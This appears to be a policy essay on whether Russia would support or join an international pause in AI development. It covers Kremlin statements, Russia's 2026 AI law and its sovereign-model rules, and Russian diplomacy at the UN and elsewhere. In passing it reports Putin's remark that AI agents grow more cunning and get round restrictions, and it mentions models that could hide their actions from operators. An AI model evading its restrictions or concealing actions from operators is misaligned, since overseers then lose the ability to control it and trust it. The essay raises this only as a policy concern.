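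The Russian government sees a use for some bans on AI. In early October Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin said the government would decide where, in sensitive fields such as critical infrastructure, only sovereign or national models may operate, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta, the Russian parliament's newspaper. This would ban foreign models in places where the state expects to be able to enforce a ban.

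### Dmitriev, Medvedev and Peskov

Kirill Dmitriev was the first to respond to the American calls. He heads the state-owned Russian Direct Investment Fund and is Putin's special envoy for investment and economic cooperation with foreign countries. On 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay, he wrote on X that you can't put the genie back in the bottle. According to the weekly Argumenty i Fakty, he was reacting to a Financial Times report that Amodei, Sam Altman and Musk supported slower development for safety.

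RT reported in its headline that Dmitriev had called a slowdown impossible, and АиФ wrote that in his view AI had gathered too much speed for anyone to stop it. Both were interpreting a single proverb in his post. Dmitriev's job is to bring foreign business to Russia, and he is not responsible for AI policy or treaties. His post matters mostly because it matches what Putin had told Carlson and would say again at Valdai. Dmitriev, who speaks to foreigners on Putin's behalf, seems to have already known Putin's position.

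Dmitry Medvedev, the former president who is now deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, wrote at greater length the next day in a Telegram post, much of which RT quotes. He wrote that the news was full of AI developers saying that humanity had rushed, that AI was dangerous and unpredictable, and that it was time to stop and take a pause. He said these fears were real.

But he accused the developers of hiding what they were afraid of. He called the prospect of AI destroying humanity "hazy", but said that software running a large factory or a transport hub could certainly cause a disaster, by making aircraft collide or destroying a nuclear power station. He thought the developers feared the lawsuits worth billions that would follow, rather than the end of the human race.

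Medvedev said that states should try to agree on principles for using AI, but that corporate greed would prevent it. He wrote that all that remained was to count on the mercy of the victor, the future superintelligence, which might take pity on its parents.

Medvedev is known for extravagant posts, and the ending is at least partly a joke. Its mention of mercy from a machine also doesn't fit the rest of the post, which treats AI's threat to humanity as hazy. Even so, he comes closer to supporting an agreement than either of the other two officials, because he thinks the danger is real and that states should try to reach one. However, he wants them to agree on principles of use, and he doesn't endorse the pause that he says the developers want.

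Medvedev's explanation of why promises to slow down will fail is weak. He blamed corporate greed two days after the head of one of the richest AI companies had asked the industry to slow down, and while Altman was publicly agreeing. Companies may well break such promises out of greed. A company can call for a slowdown and still refuse to go first, or hope for rules that hurt its rivals more. But governments can overrule companies, and the Russian government can do so more easily than most because it owns a majority of Sber. If greed is the obstacle, Russia could still propose an agreement. Medvedev also doesn't mention any interest the Russian state itself might have in continuing to develop AI.

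On 14 October, before a meeting Putin was to hold on cybersecurity, his spokesman Dmitry Peskov told journalists that AI brought "much good" but that a number of states were trying to turn it into a weapon. According to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's summary, he said that Russia had to be ready for this and that he saw no reason to give the technology up. He did not name the states, and he was not answering a question about pausing AI development.

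Of the three, Peskov is the most likely to be stating the Kremlin's current position, because that is his job. His reasoning is also the hardest for a pause agreement to overcome. A government that believes its rivals are building weapons will want its own, and will suspect that any rival proposing a halt plans to continue in secret. Inspections are the usual remedy, but they would have to include military data centres, the sites Russia would least like to open.

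### Whether the argument holds

Putin has never set out his case against a halt step by step. Pieced together from Valdai, the Carlson interview and AI Journey, with the unstated steps filled in, it runs roughly like this:

- Nobody can stop technical progress.
- A halt to AI research would be an attempt to stop technical progress.
- So a halt to AI research would fail.
- A country that holds back from a technology it cannot stop will depend on those who did not hold back.
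- So Russia should adopt AI widely and seek rules on how people and armies use it.

The opening claim is true of progress as a whole, but much less clearly true of particular technologies. No government has frozen science and industry everywhere, and those that tried it at home mostly made their countries poorer. But in 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and in 1972 states agreed to ban biological weapons. The Soviet Union helped write both treaties. Putin gave a similar example in the Carlson interview, citing the nuclear powers as states that had understood a danger and reached an agreement.

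Putin could reply that neither treaty stopped research. Nuclear testing continued underground and the weapons kept improving, while the Soviet Union secretly violated the biological weapons ban on a large scale. He could add that AI is useful to almost every business, whereas hardly anyone outside an army wants a biological weapon, so many more people would press for exceptions to an AI ban. These are serious objections. Some AI training would continue despite a ban, and some states might cheat. But a treaty that most states obey can still make a technology slower to develop, rarer and more expensive.

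The argument also depends on treating a slowdown as a halt. At Valdai, Putin raised the question of whether to slow research deliberately and answered that progress cannot be stopped. Someone who wants to slow research could agree with that. A temporary pause can succeed if it delays the most capable systems long enough to do some good, for instance while engineers learn to keep agents inside their limits. It is debatable whether the benefits of a five-year delay would outweigh its drawbacks, but Putin did not discuss this in these remarks.

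His comparison of AI to gunpowder is a poor one. A workshop could make gunpowder from charcoal, sulphur and saltpetre, and no king could inspect every workshop. Putin himself said at Valdai that AI needs infrastructure on the scale of a nuclear or hydroelectric power station, and installations that use that much electricity are difficult to hide. This supports the view that a limit on training could be enforced. Enforcement may become harder, though, because part of that electricity goes to serving customers, and developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation, which would make a secret project easier over time.

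"Impossible" can also mean that the leading countries will never agree to stop. This is a forecast about governments, including Putin's own. If every leader declines to support a pause because the others will not, the forecast will come true. It is more reasonable coming from Moscow than from Washington, because Russia cannot stop the leading developers by stopping its own. The claim that Washington and Beijing will not halt is quite convincing as a description of Russia's position in 2026. But it rests on the two governments' present policies, not on the history of humanity, and an agreement between them to halt would make it false.

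Putin plainly cares most about the step about dependence, which is persuasive if others carry on developing AI. It loses most of its force under an agreement that binds everyone, because nobody would then be pulling ahead. The existing gap would remain, though, and Putin might find being permanently behind harder to accept than a race in which he could at least claim to be competing.

The conclusion doesn't depend on the rest of the argument, since Russia could keep adopting existing models during a pause. Rules on use are worth having in any case, and a rule that only a person may order a nuclear launch would be valuable however far AI progresses.

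But rules on use work only as long as the systems follow them or a person notices when they don't, and Putin weakened his own position in November when he said that agents were growing more intelligent and more cunning and were getting round restrictions. If the most capable agents are also the best at evasion, a list of forbidden steps will protect people less with each new generation. Supporters of a pause would hold back the next generation until the controls have caught up. The alternative is to rely on better security, narrower permissions and more human supervision, which may be enough for many ordinary tasks. In the TASS report, Putin only asks his audience to bear the problem in mind.

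### Putin's own condition for an agreement

In 2024 Putin said that the time for an agreement would come when humanity recognised the threat from uncontrolled AI. By the end of 2026 he had described most of such a threat himself, which would make it hard for him to maintain that the danger is still unknown. He listed the loss of control over technology among the routes to universal destruction. He also said that AI was already taking decisions by its own judgment, that its limits in security were a matter of human survival, and that agents were evading restrictions. On 22 September, according to Vedomosti, he spoke of the threat from the spread of AI and called it the main challenge in information and communications technology.

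Putin's condition is that humanity recognise the threat of AI, and he can argue in two ways that this has not happened yet. The simpler argument is that humanity includes Trump, who rejects global control of AI, so Putin can wait for as long as Washington disagrees. He also never said how many governments must recognise the threat or how anyone would know that they had, so he can decide for himself when the condition is met.

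The other way is to locate the danger in how people use AI. In most of the Valdai address, the danger came from people who tune algorithms to make everyone alike and from armies that hand decisions to machines. Someone who sees the threat this way will want rules for armies and companies but will see no need to limit the training of models. Peskov's warning about states that turn AI into a weapon also concerns how people use it. Of the remarks reported from 2026, the ones about loss of control and cunning agents fit this view least well, because they describe systems doing things nobody asked them to do.

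Waiting for recognition is also risky by Putin's own account. He said at Valdai that AI moves too fast for people to forecast its consequences. Elsewhere in the address, speaking of weapons that could destroy all life, he warned that the moment when nothing could be changed any more might come "unexpectedly for everyone", according to RTVI. The nuclear powers signed their first test ban ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, so recognition came from a near disaster. Someone who expects the next danger to arrive without warning has a reason to want an agreement before a crisis. Putin's wish for rules "in time" suggests that he sees this, at least for rules on use.

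If Putin decided that his condition was met, he would still be committed to less than a pause. He predicted to Carlson that there would be an agreement on how to regulate AI, but said in the same answer that nobody could stop the research. A treaty that required human control over nuclear launches, or that specified which steps an AI agent may not take alone, would satisfy everything he has promised. To support a limit on training, he would have to accept that some systems are too dangerous to build until the controls exist, and none of his reported statements goes that far.

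### Proposing a pause and joining one

Putin's remarks at Valdai show that Russia would not propose a pause. Nobody in these exchanges asked him what Russia would do if the United States and China had already agreed on one. His remarks don't necessarily mean that Russia would refuse to join, because the reasons he and his officials gave apply very unevenly to proposing a pause and joining one.

Putin and Dmitriev both objected that a slowdown would not work, and neither said that it would be bad for Russia. Their objection would no longer hold if the two leading countries showed that they could slow down. Medvedev's obstacle was corporate greed, and a signed agreement would mean that governments had overcome it. All three men could then support the agreement without admitting that they had been wrong about the danger, because none of them had denied it.

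Russia also had little to gain by proposing a pause in the autumn of 2026. It was several years behind, so a proposal would have looked like an attempt to hold back the leading countries, and Trump had already said that he did not want a pause. Putin would probably have stayed silent whether or not he would welcome a pause that others had arranged, so his silence is little evidence of whether he would join one.

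At the same Valdai session, Putin said that Russia had offered, and was still offering, to reopen talks on restraining the arms race but had received no reply, according to RIA Novosti's Crimean service. He shrugged this off with a Russian proverb meaning roughly that if the answer is no, there is nothing to discuss. He evidently thinks diplomacy can limit progress in missiles, and he is willing to propose such limits when it suits him. He also boasted that Russia had modernised 98 per cent of its nuclear forces and that no other nuclear power had strategic missile troops as modern. Russia would negotiate over nuclear weapons as an equal of the United States, but it is not an equal in AI. This may explain better than the history of gunpowder why he offers arms talks but says halting AI is impossible.

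Peskov's worry is the one that would remain after an agreement between Washington and Beijing, and it might even grow. If Moscow believes that other states are turning AI into a weapon, it will want a way to find out what their military laboratories are secretly doing despite the treaty. Putin also complained at Valdai that Western countries have too much influence in the United Nations and that some international bodies serve one country or a small group of them. A pause that two governments designed and then presented to the rest would invite the same complaint.

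## Russia's AI strategies and laws

Russia's first permanent federal law on AI had been in force for a month when Putin said at Valdai that it would be good to work out rules for AI in time. The law followed two versions of a national strategy, an ethics code and several temporary test regimes. Russia's texts contain very little of what a government that feared increasingly capable AI could adopt, such as limits on model capability, mandatory safety tests before release, or at least a warning about the loss of human control. The plainest warning is in the ethics code, which is voluntary.

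### The strategy, the ethics code and the test regimes

Putin's decree of 10 October 2019 called for the "accelerated development" of AI. According to the introduction to CSET's English translation, *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019), the attached strategy set goals for 2024 and 2030 that would make Russia a leading AI power. The strategy describes general-purpose or "strong" AI as a hard scientific problem and says that solving it could have both good and bad consequences. It attributes the bad ones to the social and technological changes that accompany AI, which sounds more like a worry about jobs than about control. It sets no limit on capability. Like any Russian strategy, it sets objectives for ministries and puts no direct duties on private developers.

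Putin revised the strategy in February 2024, after the release of ChatGPT and the Western sanctions. According to the technology news site CNews, the new text noted that the leading models of 2019 had at most 1.5 billion parameters, while some models of 2022 had more than a trillion. Its main concern was Russia's ability to keep up. It cited shortages of compute, skilled people and private investment, and a growing risk of dependence on "unscrupulous suppliers". The dangers it listed for generative models were banned information, copyright infringement and wrong answers.

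According to CNews, the revision also barred delegating decisions to algorithms. Like Putin's Valdai rule on human decisions, the ban limits what officials may do with a finished system, however capable it is.

Russian companies and officials signed the ethics code in Moscow in October 2021. Kommersant describes it as a set of principles for responsible use. One clause deals with recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system would repeatedly make itself more capable. It recommends that signatories work together to prevent threats from "strong" AI, and says that the state should control the use of such AI. Few official or semi-official Russian documents come closer to the concerns behind a pause. But signing is voluntary, the code covers only civilian AI, and a company that ignores the clause faces no penalty. Still, the clause shows that people close to Russian AI policy knew the argument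 about self-improving systems a year before ChatGPT appeared.

Russia's test regimes loosened restrictions on AI companies. A law of April 2020 gave AI companies in Moscow easier access to anonymised personal data for five years. Another law, from July 2020, lets the government suspend specific rules for specific companies for a limited time, and driverless lorries have run between Moscow and St Petersburg under it. Since 2024, companies in these regimes have had to insure themselves against harm their AI causes. Testing is supervised, and a company must apply, accept conditions and answer for accidents. But the regimes are for companies that want to do something the ordinary rules forbid, so a chatbot developer that breaks no existing rule has no reason to apply.

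These texts did not form a settled system. Neznamov, Chache and Churilova, who all worked for Sberbank, still treated the direction of Russian regulation as an open question in *What is “Regulatory Path” for Russia?* (2025).

### Putin's orders of 2026

At the Kremlin meeting of April 2026, Putin told the government to design a funding scheme for the national adoption plan, according to Business Magazine. The state, private business and state corporations are to contribute, and the government is to draw on the defence sector's resources. Heads of ministries must publish regular reports on how they are introducing AI. Having to show progress in public every few months encourages them to adopt AI quickly rather than delay a doubtful system. Putin also said that regulation should stimulate development and must not hinder it.

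The risk assessment he ordered at the same meeting was to cover the dangers of using AI in sensitive areas and its growing influence on people's lives, and to propose preventive measures, according to Azatutyun, the Armenian service of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty. The presidential commission had until the end of the year to present programmes for rapid adoption. A serious study could cover the loss of human control, but the order, as reported, concerns where AI is used and doesn't mention how capable the models are.

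Later that month, Putin said that Russia had to find its own "optimal, balanced model" of regulation while taking foreign experience into account, according to the Emirati news agency WAM (2026). The trade publication Sostav reported that the government had drafted the national adoption plan by late November.

At AI Journey in November, Putin proposed updating the strategy, which then ran to 2030, and extending it to 2036. According to Expert, he said that Russia must set its own requirements for the safety, quality and behaviour of its models. He asked for protection against criminal uses of AI such as cyberattacks, but "without excessive restrictions", and for insurance against the errors of autonomous systems. The updated strategy could be the first to contain rules for autonomous systems if it adopts his proposed limits on AI agents. However, its standards would be Russian, and a pause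 agreement would need standards that other governments could check.

### From the March draft to the July law

The digital ministry published its first draft of an AI law, whose title began "On the Fundamentals of State Regulation", on 18 March 2026. The draft covered AI from development through introduction to use, the law firm BGP Litigation noted. Its heaviest duties fell on the owners of AI services. They would have had to tell users they were dealing with AI, label synthetic content in a form readable by people and machines, and build in safeguards against unlawful use, according to KKMP. Vedomosti quoted Deputy Prime Minister Grigorenko as saying there would be special requirements for AI in government and other "sensitive" fields, but no mandatory rules for using it in the commercial sector.

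The president's council on civil legislation soon objected that some of the draft's provisions contradicted the Civil Code and undermined copyright, according to Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The government then dropped a ban on cross-border AI services, the category of "trusted models" and the rules on who pays for harm. www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026) reported that the government had also removed mandatory labelling and left rules on data centres and cross-border models to later regulations. The government also renamed the bill "On Supporting the Development of Artificial Intelligence Technologies".

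The new version covered only models with at least a billion parameters. Chulpan Gossamova, who heads the industry association Digital Economy, welcomed this because it spared small developers excessive regulation, according to Mail.ru.

The government sent the bill to the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, on 25 June. Deputies passed it in all three readings within two days, finishing on 8 July, CNews reported. The upper house approved it on 17 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Federation Council adopted Bill on Supporting the Development of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2026), and Putin signed it on 26 July. The March draft would have taken effect in September 2027, but with most of the restrictions removed, the government moved the start date a year earlier.

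### What the law defines and whom it covers

Federal Law No. 243-FZ defines AI as a set of technological solutions that imitates human cognitive functions and, on specific tasks, achieves results comparable to or better than those of human intellectual work. Those functions include improving itself and finding solutions without a ready-made algorithm. Klerk, a Russian site for accountants and businesses, traces the wording to the 2019 decree and the 2020 law on the Moscow experiment.

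The law defines a large foundation model as a program that performs intellectual tasks at or above the human level and learns from data to find patterns, make decisions or predict results toward goals that a person has set. It must also serve as a basis for other software, handle many different tasks and contain at least a billion parameters.

Both definitions include systems that surpass people, and the definition of AI also includes systems that improve themselves, which supporters of a pause fear most. The law imposes no special duties on either kind of system. The threshold of a billion parameters determines which models the law covers but doesn't limit their size. It is also very low, since the leading models had passed it by 2019. The law treats a model of several trillion parameters the same as one of a billion, whereas the European Union's AI Act has a higher tier for the most capable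 models, whose developers must test them for serious risks and reduce those risks.

The law's principles are broader than the duties it imposes. One is technological independence, which CNews describes as keeping national control over critical technologies and replacing foreign products or exporting Russian ones. Others are human rights and freedoms, respect for a person's autonomy and free will, and support for Russian developers. The traditional values that models must respect include patriotism, service to the fatherland, strong families, mercy and historical memory.

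The principle of security covers threats to the constitutional order, defence, life, health and property, and the stable functioning of the models. A government worried about losing control of AI could base rules on this wording, although the account of the principles does not mention that danger. The law also calls for a risk-based approach, with requirements that depend on the likelihood and scale of harm. Harm includes damage to the state's technological independence as well as to people's lives and health. An official could therefore treat a harmless foreign model as a risk because it is foreign.

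### Powers, support and labels

Under the law, Putin approves the national strategy and can issue separate rules for models used in defence, state security, policing, diplomacy and public administration, according to the Moskva news agency. The government decides on state support and on where only Russian models may operate. It can also impose requirements to prevent risks in particular sectors, but needs the central bank's agreement for those in finance. This last power matters most for safety, because the government could use it to require tests in hospitals or power stations without going back to parliament. However, because it applies sector by sector, it is poorly suited to limiting the training of a general-purpose model that belongs to no sector.

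State support goes only to sovereign models and "national" models, which may contain some foreign components. Their developers can receive money, property, guarantees and information from the state, and may train on government data under a procedure that a security agency must approve, Mail.ru reported. They may also train on copyrighted works without permission if they obtained a copy lawfully or the work is openly available. According to Klerk, developers owe authors no payment, and authors cannot opt out.

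In return, according to Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), developers of these models must take measures to keep the model secure, establish rules for operating it, and keep technical documentation detailed enough for someone to judge whether the model is safe to use. A developer that doesn't seek either status has none of these duties.

The labelling duty applies to websites, apps and social networks with more than 500,000 Russian users a day. According to Pepeliaev Group, it covers only those that also let users create personal pages and share information, carry content in Russian or another language of Russia's peoples, and can show advertising to consumers in Russia. The owner must let users label audio or visual material as AI-made, but users do not have to do so. Klerk reports that a bill introduced after the signing, No. 1317978-8, would make owners of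 AI services responsible for labelling.

The general provisions of Russia's first AI law took effect on 1 September 2026. The rules on model status, labels, copyright and developers' duties take effect on 1 March 2027. *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026), by the Russian law firm sl.legal, notes that violators will be liable but that the authorities have yet to introduce specific penalties. For now, victims of faulty AI systems have to rely on the Civil Code and usually claim against the company that used the system.

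### What a developer must do before release

Suppose that in April 2027 a Russian company wants to offer the public a new model it has trained, with 200 billion parameters, that writes text and makes pictures. Under Law 243-FZ, it can do so without getting a licence, notifying anyone or passing a safety test. It must tell users who owns what they create with the model and on what terms they may use it, and it must let them label the pictures. The ordinary rules on personal data, advertising and illegal content also apply.

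If the company also wants state support, or customers in fields reserved for Russian models, it has more to do. It must apply for sovereign status under the law and the draft rules that the digital ministry published in November 2026, as CNews and Vedomosti describe them:

1. The company proves that Russian state bodies, or Russian citizens with no other nationality, control more than half of its votes. It must answer users' queries and store their data in Russian-owned data centres inside the country.
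2. It shows that it develops the model itself at every stage and could repeat the whole process, including the training and the matrix of initial coefficients (the numbers the model starts from).
3. The Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences examines whether the model complies with Russian law and the "cultural context".
4. The company applies to the digital ministry, which checks the documents and sends them to the security agencies for approval.
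5. The government commission on digital development decides, on a recommendation from its AI subcommittee.
6. The ministry enters the model in a public register.

These steps amount to a real inspection, with an outside laboratory and a possible veto by the security services. But the examination, as the ministry describes it, covers legality and culture and does not cover whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon, break into computer networks or hide its actions from its operators. The security agencies might consider these risks privately, since the published summaries do not give their criteria. The law also does not require the company to wait for the outcome before releasing the model. A company that is refused the status loses subsidies and some customers but can still sell to everyone else.

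Under the draft rules, a model would qualify as national only if its developer is free to train it further, even if this changes its functions and properties. The ministry wants to prevent foreign licences from stopping the development of a Russian product. To join a pause treaty like MIRI's draft, Russian officials would have to restrict a freedom that they are about to require.

### Foreign models inside Russia

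The law lets ordinary companies and citizens keep using foreign models, and a Russian developer can build a national model on a foreign one released under an open licence. According to Denuo, Russian businesses already build on the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek, for example. The ownership rule is also looser than the word "sovereign" suggests, because a foreign partner can hold just under half of the votes.

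The government will impose the restrictions through a list of fields open only to sovereign and national models. According to Interfax, the timetable submitted with the bill gave the digital ministry until 1 November 2026 to draft this list with the FSB and FSTEC, the federal agency for technical security and export control. Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) gives government information systems as an example of a "sensitive" area. Models already in use in such fields on 1 March 2027 can stay until 1 September 2032, provided their data remains in Russia. A hospital or bank using a foreign model would therefore have five and a half years to replace it.

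Such long deadlines suggest that the government knows how much Russia relies on foreign technology. bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026) argues that the law inadvertently reveals this, because almost all of Russia's major AI models have foreign foundations. That claim is sweeping, since Russian companies also train their own models. But it would explain why the law has a national category, because few models might have qualified for support if they had to be fully Russian.

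This dependence gives Russia a stake in whether other countries pause AI development. If Chinese companies stopped training and publishing better models, Russian developers who build on them would lose their cheapest way to improve, but they would also fall behind foreign competitors more slowly. Sber and other companies that can afford to train models from scratch might gain from the slower competition, while smaller developers would probably be worse off.

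### Critics and official replies

Russian companies mostly complain that lawmakers are slow and might burden them. Rossiyskaya Gazeta collected their views in October 2026, after a group of experts published a separate draft law on the safe use of AI. That draft would create a register of trusted AI systems, let people refuse to deal with AI in certain cases, and require a person to review important decisions. It comes closer to protecting people from AI than anything in Law 243-FZ, but it has no official standing.

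Valentin Malykh of MWS AI, a subsidiary of the telecoms company MTS, told the newspaper that new leading models now appeared every week, while the average bill had taken about half a year to pass through the last Duma. The AI law, however, passed in a month. Sergei Karpovich of the technology group T1 warned that mandatory approval of every model update would consume considerable resources without ruling out errors. He is right that tests can't rule out errors, but they can find some dangerous faults before release, and the state could require them only for major updates of the largest models.

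Some people in the article opposed checks, but the entrepreneur Denis Astafyev wanted companies in high-risk fields such as medicine to monitor their systems, record failures and retest after important changes. He saw no point in doing the same for a program that makes greeting cards. Like Putin's, his approach covers how people use a model, not how developers train it.

Lawyers have criticised the law as vague. Denuo points out that it doesn't specify the security measures that developers must take. A proposed change to the rules on foreign investment would make the "introduction" and "circulation" of AI technologies a strategic activity. The law firm Firm.One warns that because the AI law doesn't define these words, a company that merely uses some AI in its products might need government permission to accept foreign money. Firm.One also expects that state support and reserved markets could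 expose the favoured developers to antitrust action as dominant companies.

The greater worry for users is surveillance and censorship. Under the March draft, AI services with more than 500,000 users a day would have become "organisers of information dissemination". Companies with this status must store users' communications and give the security services access to them. Privacy International, a British rights group, argued against these powers before the European Court of Human Rights in *Podchasov v. Russia*, a case about Telegram. The court ruled in 2024 that the powers violated the right to privacy. Lawyers' summaries of the final AI law do not include these requirements, but the authorities can still apply the existing legislation to a service that lets users exchange messages.

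The final law creates a risk of censorship. To obtain sovereign or national status, a model must comply with Russian legislation, which since March 2022 has made it a crime to spread what the state considers false information about the armed forces. Developers who want state support therefore have good reason to train their chatbots to avoid discussing the war or to repeat the official version. The terms "historical memory" and "service to the fatherland" are vague enough to cover many other subjects.

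Officials present the values test as an advantage. Grigorenko said it had been important "to give Russian AI its own color" and to encourage its use in critical fields, according to Interfax. On the upper house's website, Senator Artyom Sheikin answered the complaint about vagueness by writing that overly strict rules could slow development, while a lack of clear requirements would increase the risks for citizens, business and the state. He thinks a general law that the government can refine through regulations best suits a fast-moving technology. This is a reasonable way to write rules for AI, provided the government then writes the safety requirements. The November drafts contain much more detail on how a model becomes officially Russian than on how its developer should prove it safe.

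### What "regulation" means in Russian law

These texts promote Russian AI and control who builds it, where it runs and what it tells people. The controls on content are strict and could become stricter. The state has shown much less interest in controlling how capable AI systems are, and the changes of 2026 suggest that this is deliberate. When the government had to choose between imposing duties on companies and speeding up development, it removed the duties and kept its support for AI.

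The law is only moderate evidence of how Putin would respond to an international pause. Almost no government limits the capability of its own companies' models while its rivals continue developing theirs, so the absence of a cap in Russia is unsurprising. The texts are better evidence of what a pause would require of him. He would have to suspend the law's goal of globally competitive Russian models and tell officials whom he has ordered to speed up AI that part of the programme must stop.

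The state also lacks some of the tools it would need to enforce a pause. The public register will list only models whose developers apply for a status, so it will miss any that a company trains in private. The law doesn't require developers to report how much computation they use or to announce training runs in advance. A pause would require both, but the government could add these requirements quickly, since it can get an AI law through parliament in a month.

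Existing Russian law would not prevent Putin from joining an AI pause treaty. Under Article 15 of the constitution, an international treaty overrides an ordinary statute that conflicts with it. But under Article 79, as amended in Putin's 2020 constitutional reform, Russia will not carry out decisions of international bodies that are based on an unconstitutional interpretation of a treaty. Putin could therefore sign a pause treaty and later invoke Russian law to reject an order from the treaty's council.

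## Russia in international forums on civilian AI

Russian diplomats defend the freedom to reject an outside body's decisions, which Article 79 protects in Russian law. They have had many occasions to do so since 2023, when governments began to meet regularly about AI. Western hosts kept Russia out of some meetings. At others Russia voted, objected or stood aside, and in July 2026 it signed a treaty that founded an AI organisation in Shanghai. Most of the texts at issue were non-binding, the second of the four degrees of endorsement, but the Shanghai treaty reaches the third.

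### The AI summits

Britain held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It invited China but not Russia, which had been waging its full-scale war on Ukraine for 20 months. The 28 participating countries and the European Union declared that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU agreed to identify thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe. Russia was absent again, so it has not had to accept or reject either text.

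About 60 countries, including China and India, signed the closing statement of the Paris summit in February 2025. The United States and Britain refused, and Russia did not sign either. India hosted the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026. This time Russia took part and endorsed the declaration, along with the United States, China and dozens of other countries.

The New Delhi declaration dealt mainly with spreading the benefits of AI and giving poorer countries access to it, and it set no limits on AI development. Russia's endorsement is therefore weak evidence of what it would have done at the earlier Bletchley summit, where governments discussed the dangers of the most capable models.

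### Russia in the General Assembly

Other countries cannot exclude Russia from discussions of AI at the United Nations. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted two resolutions on civilian AI without a vote. The United States proposed one in March on safe and trustworthy systems, and China proposed one in July on helping developing countries build AI skills and infrastructure. Russia did not request a vote on either resolution, and neither was binding.

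Russia was much less accommodating that September, when the Assembly met to adopt the Pact for the Future, a statement of aims with a Global Digital Compact attached. The compact called for a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on governing it. Russia proposed amending the pact to say that the UN could not intervene in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction. The Republic of the Congo, on behalf of the African states, moved that the Assembly take no action on the amendment. The motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. Only Belarus, North Korea, Iran, Nicaragua, Sudan and Syria voted with Russia. The Assembly then adopted the pact without a vote, and Russia distanced itself from the consensus.

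The amendment would have changed little in law, because Article 2 of the UN Charter already contains almost the same words. Russia was willing to be heavily isolated to have the principle repeated, so this vote is better evidence of its policy than its silence over the two AI resolutions. The principle also matters for a pause, because a company's training runs are a domestic matter until its government agrees by treaty to open them to others. African states led the effort to stop the amendment, which must have been awkward for Moscow, since Russian diplomats regularly claim to defend the interests of developing countries in AI.

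Russia nonetheless accepted the panel and the dialogue that grew out of the compact. Assembly resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025 limits both to civilian AI and allows the panel's reports to inform policy but not prescribe it. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with Russia in favour and the United States against.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva in July 2026. Deputy Foreign Minister Alexander Alimov told RIA Novosti that Russia had supported its creation and that it gave every state a chance to be heard. He wanted governments to discuss AI at the UN rather than in "closed formats", because in his view only the UN could guarantee sovereign equality and non-interference. According to News.ru, he also offered to share Russia's specialists, science and energy with countries that want to develop sovereign AI. Russia probably has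 the most to offer in energy.

Russian speakers do raise human control at such meetings. In a statement that the Russian Federation (2025) submitted to a UN panel on science and technology, the head of the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology described AI agents as "virtual employees". He said the limits of their authority became a key question as their autonomy grew, and that people must still make the final decisions. This was a year before Putin asked for legal limits on agents. But the institute's head listed human oversight, along with false answers and bad data, among the problems to solve before companies could fully adopt AI. Much of the rest of the statement promoted his institute's work, including railway timetables in Kazakhstan and football-playing robots.

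### UNESCO and the Council of Europe

All UNESCO members, including Russia, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in November 2021. Under the recommendation, governments should not use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, and people should not, as a rule, cede life-and-death decisions to it. Moscow's police, however, use a large network of facial-recognition cameras. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Glukhin v. Russia* that the authorities had violated the rights of a man whom they had apparently traced with this technology after he protested alone in the metro. The recommendation does not provide for inspections or penalties, so Russia could agree to it without changing what its police do.

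The Council of Europe (2024) opened its convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. It was the first binding international treaty on AI. The organisation had expelled Russia in March 2022 over the invasion of Ukraine, and the committee that drafted the convention began work the following month. Russia had belonged to an earlier committee that studied whether such a treaty was feasible, but had no part in the negotiations. It can now join only if it is invited and every party to the convention agrees. Russia's absence shows that its war can keep it out of negotiations on other subjects, but it is not evidence of Russia's position on a pause in AI development, because the convention does not limit how capable AI may become.

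### The Security Council

Russia has been least willing to discuss AI in the UN Security Council, the UN body where it has the most power. When Britain called the Council's first meeting on AI in July 2023, Russian Deputy Ambassador Dmitry Polyansky questioned whether the Council should take up the subject. He preferred a discussion among experts on specialised platforms, which he said could take several years. He also opposed creating supranational bodies to oversee AI.

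Alexander Repkin, another deputy ambassador, took the same position at the briefing of 23 September 2026, according to the Russian legal news agency RAPSI. He said that Western countries predominated in the Council and wanted to consolidate their superiority in AI, so there was a high risk that they would impose a selfish approach on everyone else. He also said that Africa, Asia and Latin America had too few seats for the Global South to be properly heard. He wanted the UN's new Global Mechanism on information security to deal with cyberattacks that use AI, and the expert group in Geneva to keep dealing with autonomous weapons.

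Repkin had a point about representation. Those three regions have almost three-quarters of the UN's members but held only eight of the Council's fifteen seats in 2026. His warning about the West is less convincing. NATO members held six seats, a resolution needs nine votes, and Russia has a veto, so the West could not entrench its lead in AI through a binding Council decision unless Russia allowed it. Western members can, however, choose the subject when they preside, as France did that month, and make Russia defend an unpopular position in public.

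France had circulated a paper to guide the discussion. Repkin replied that it was counterproductive to look at AI only as a source of risk, and mentioned AI's reliability, safety and speed. He accepted that there were risks and said human control was the main way to reduce them. His examples were mostly military: more reliable systems, fewer types of target, limits on where and for how long a system operates, and the ability to step in and switch it off. But he said that each state decides the specific forms of control for itself. If governments decide what counts as human control, no one can check whether they are complying with a treaty that requires it.

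Russia was closer to the United States on international supervision of AI than the rest of the debate would suggest. The United States wants to keep the UN away from its AI industry, while Russia wants governments to discuss AI at the UN, provided the UN has no power to supervise anyone. Both positions rule out an international body with authority over national AI programmes, which strict verification of a pause would require.

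### BRICS, Shanghai and Astana

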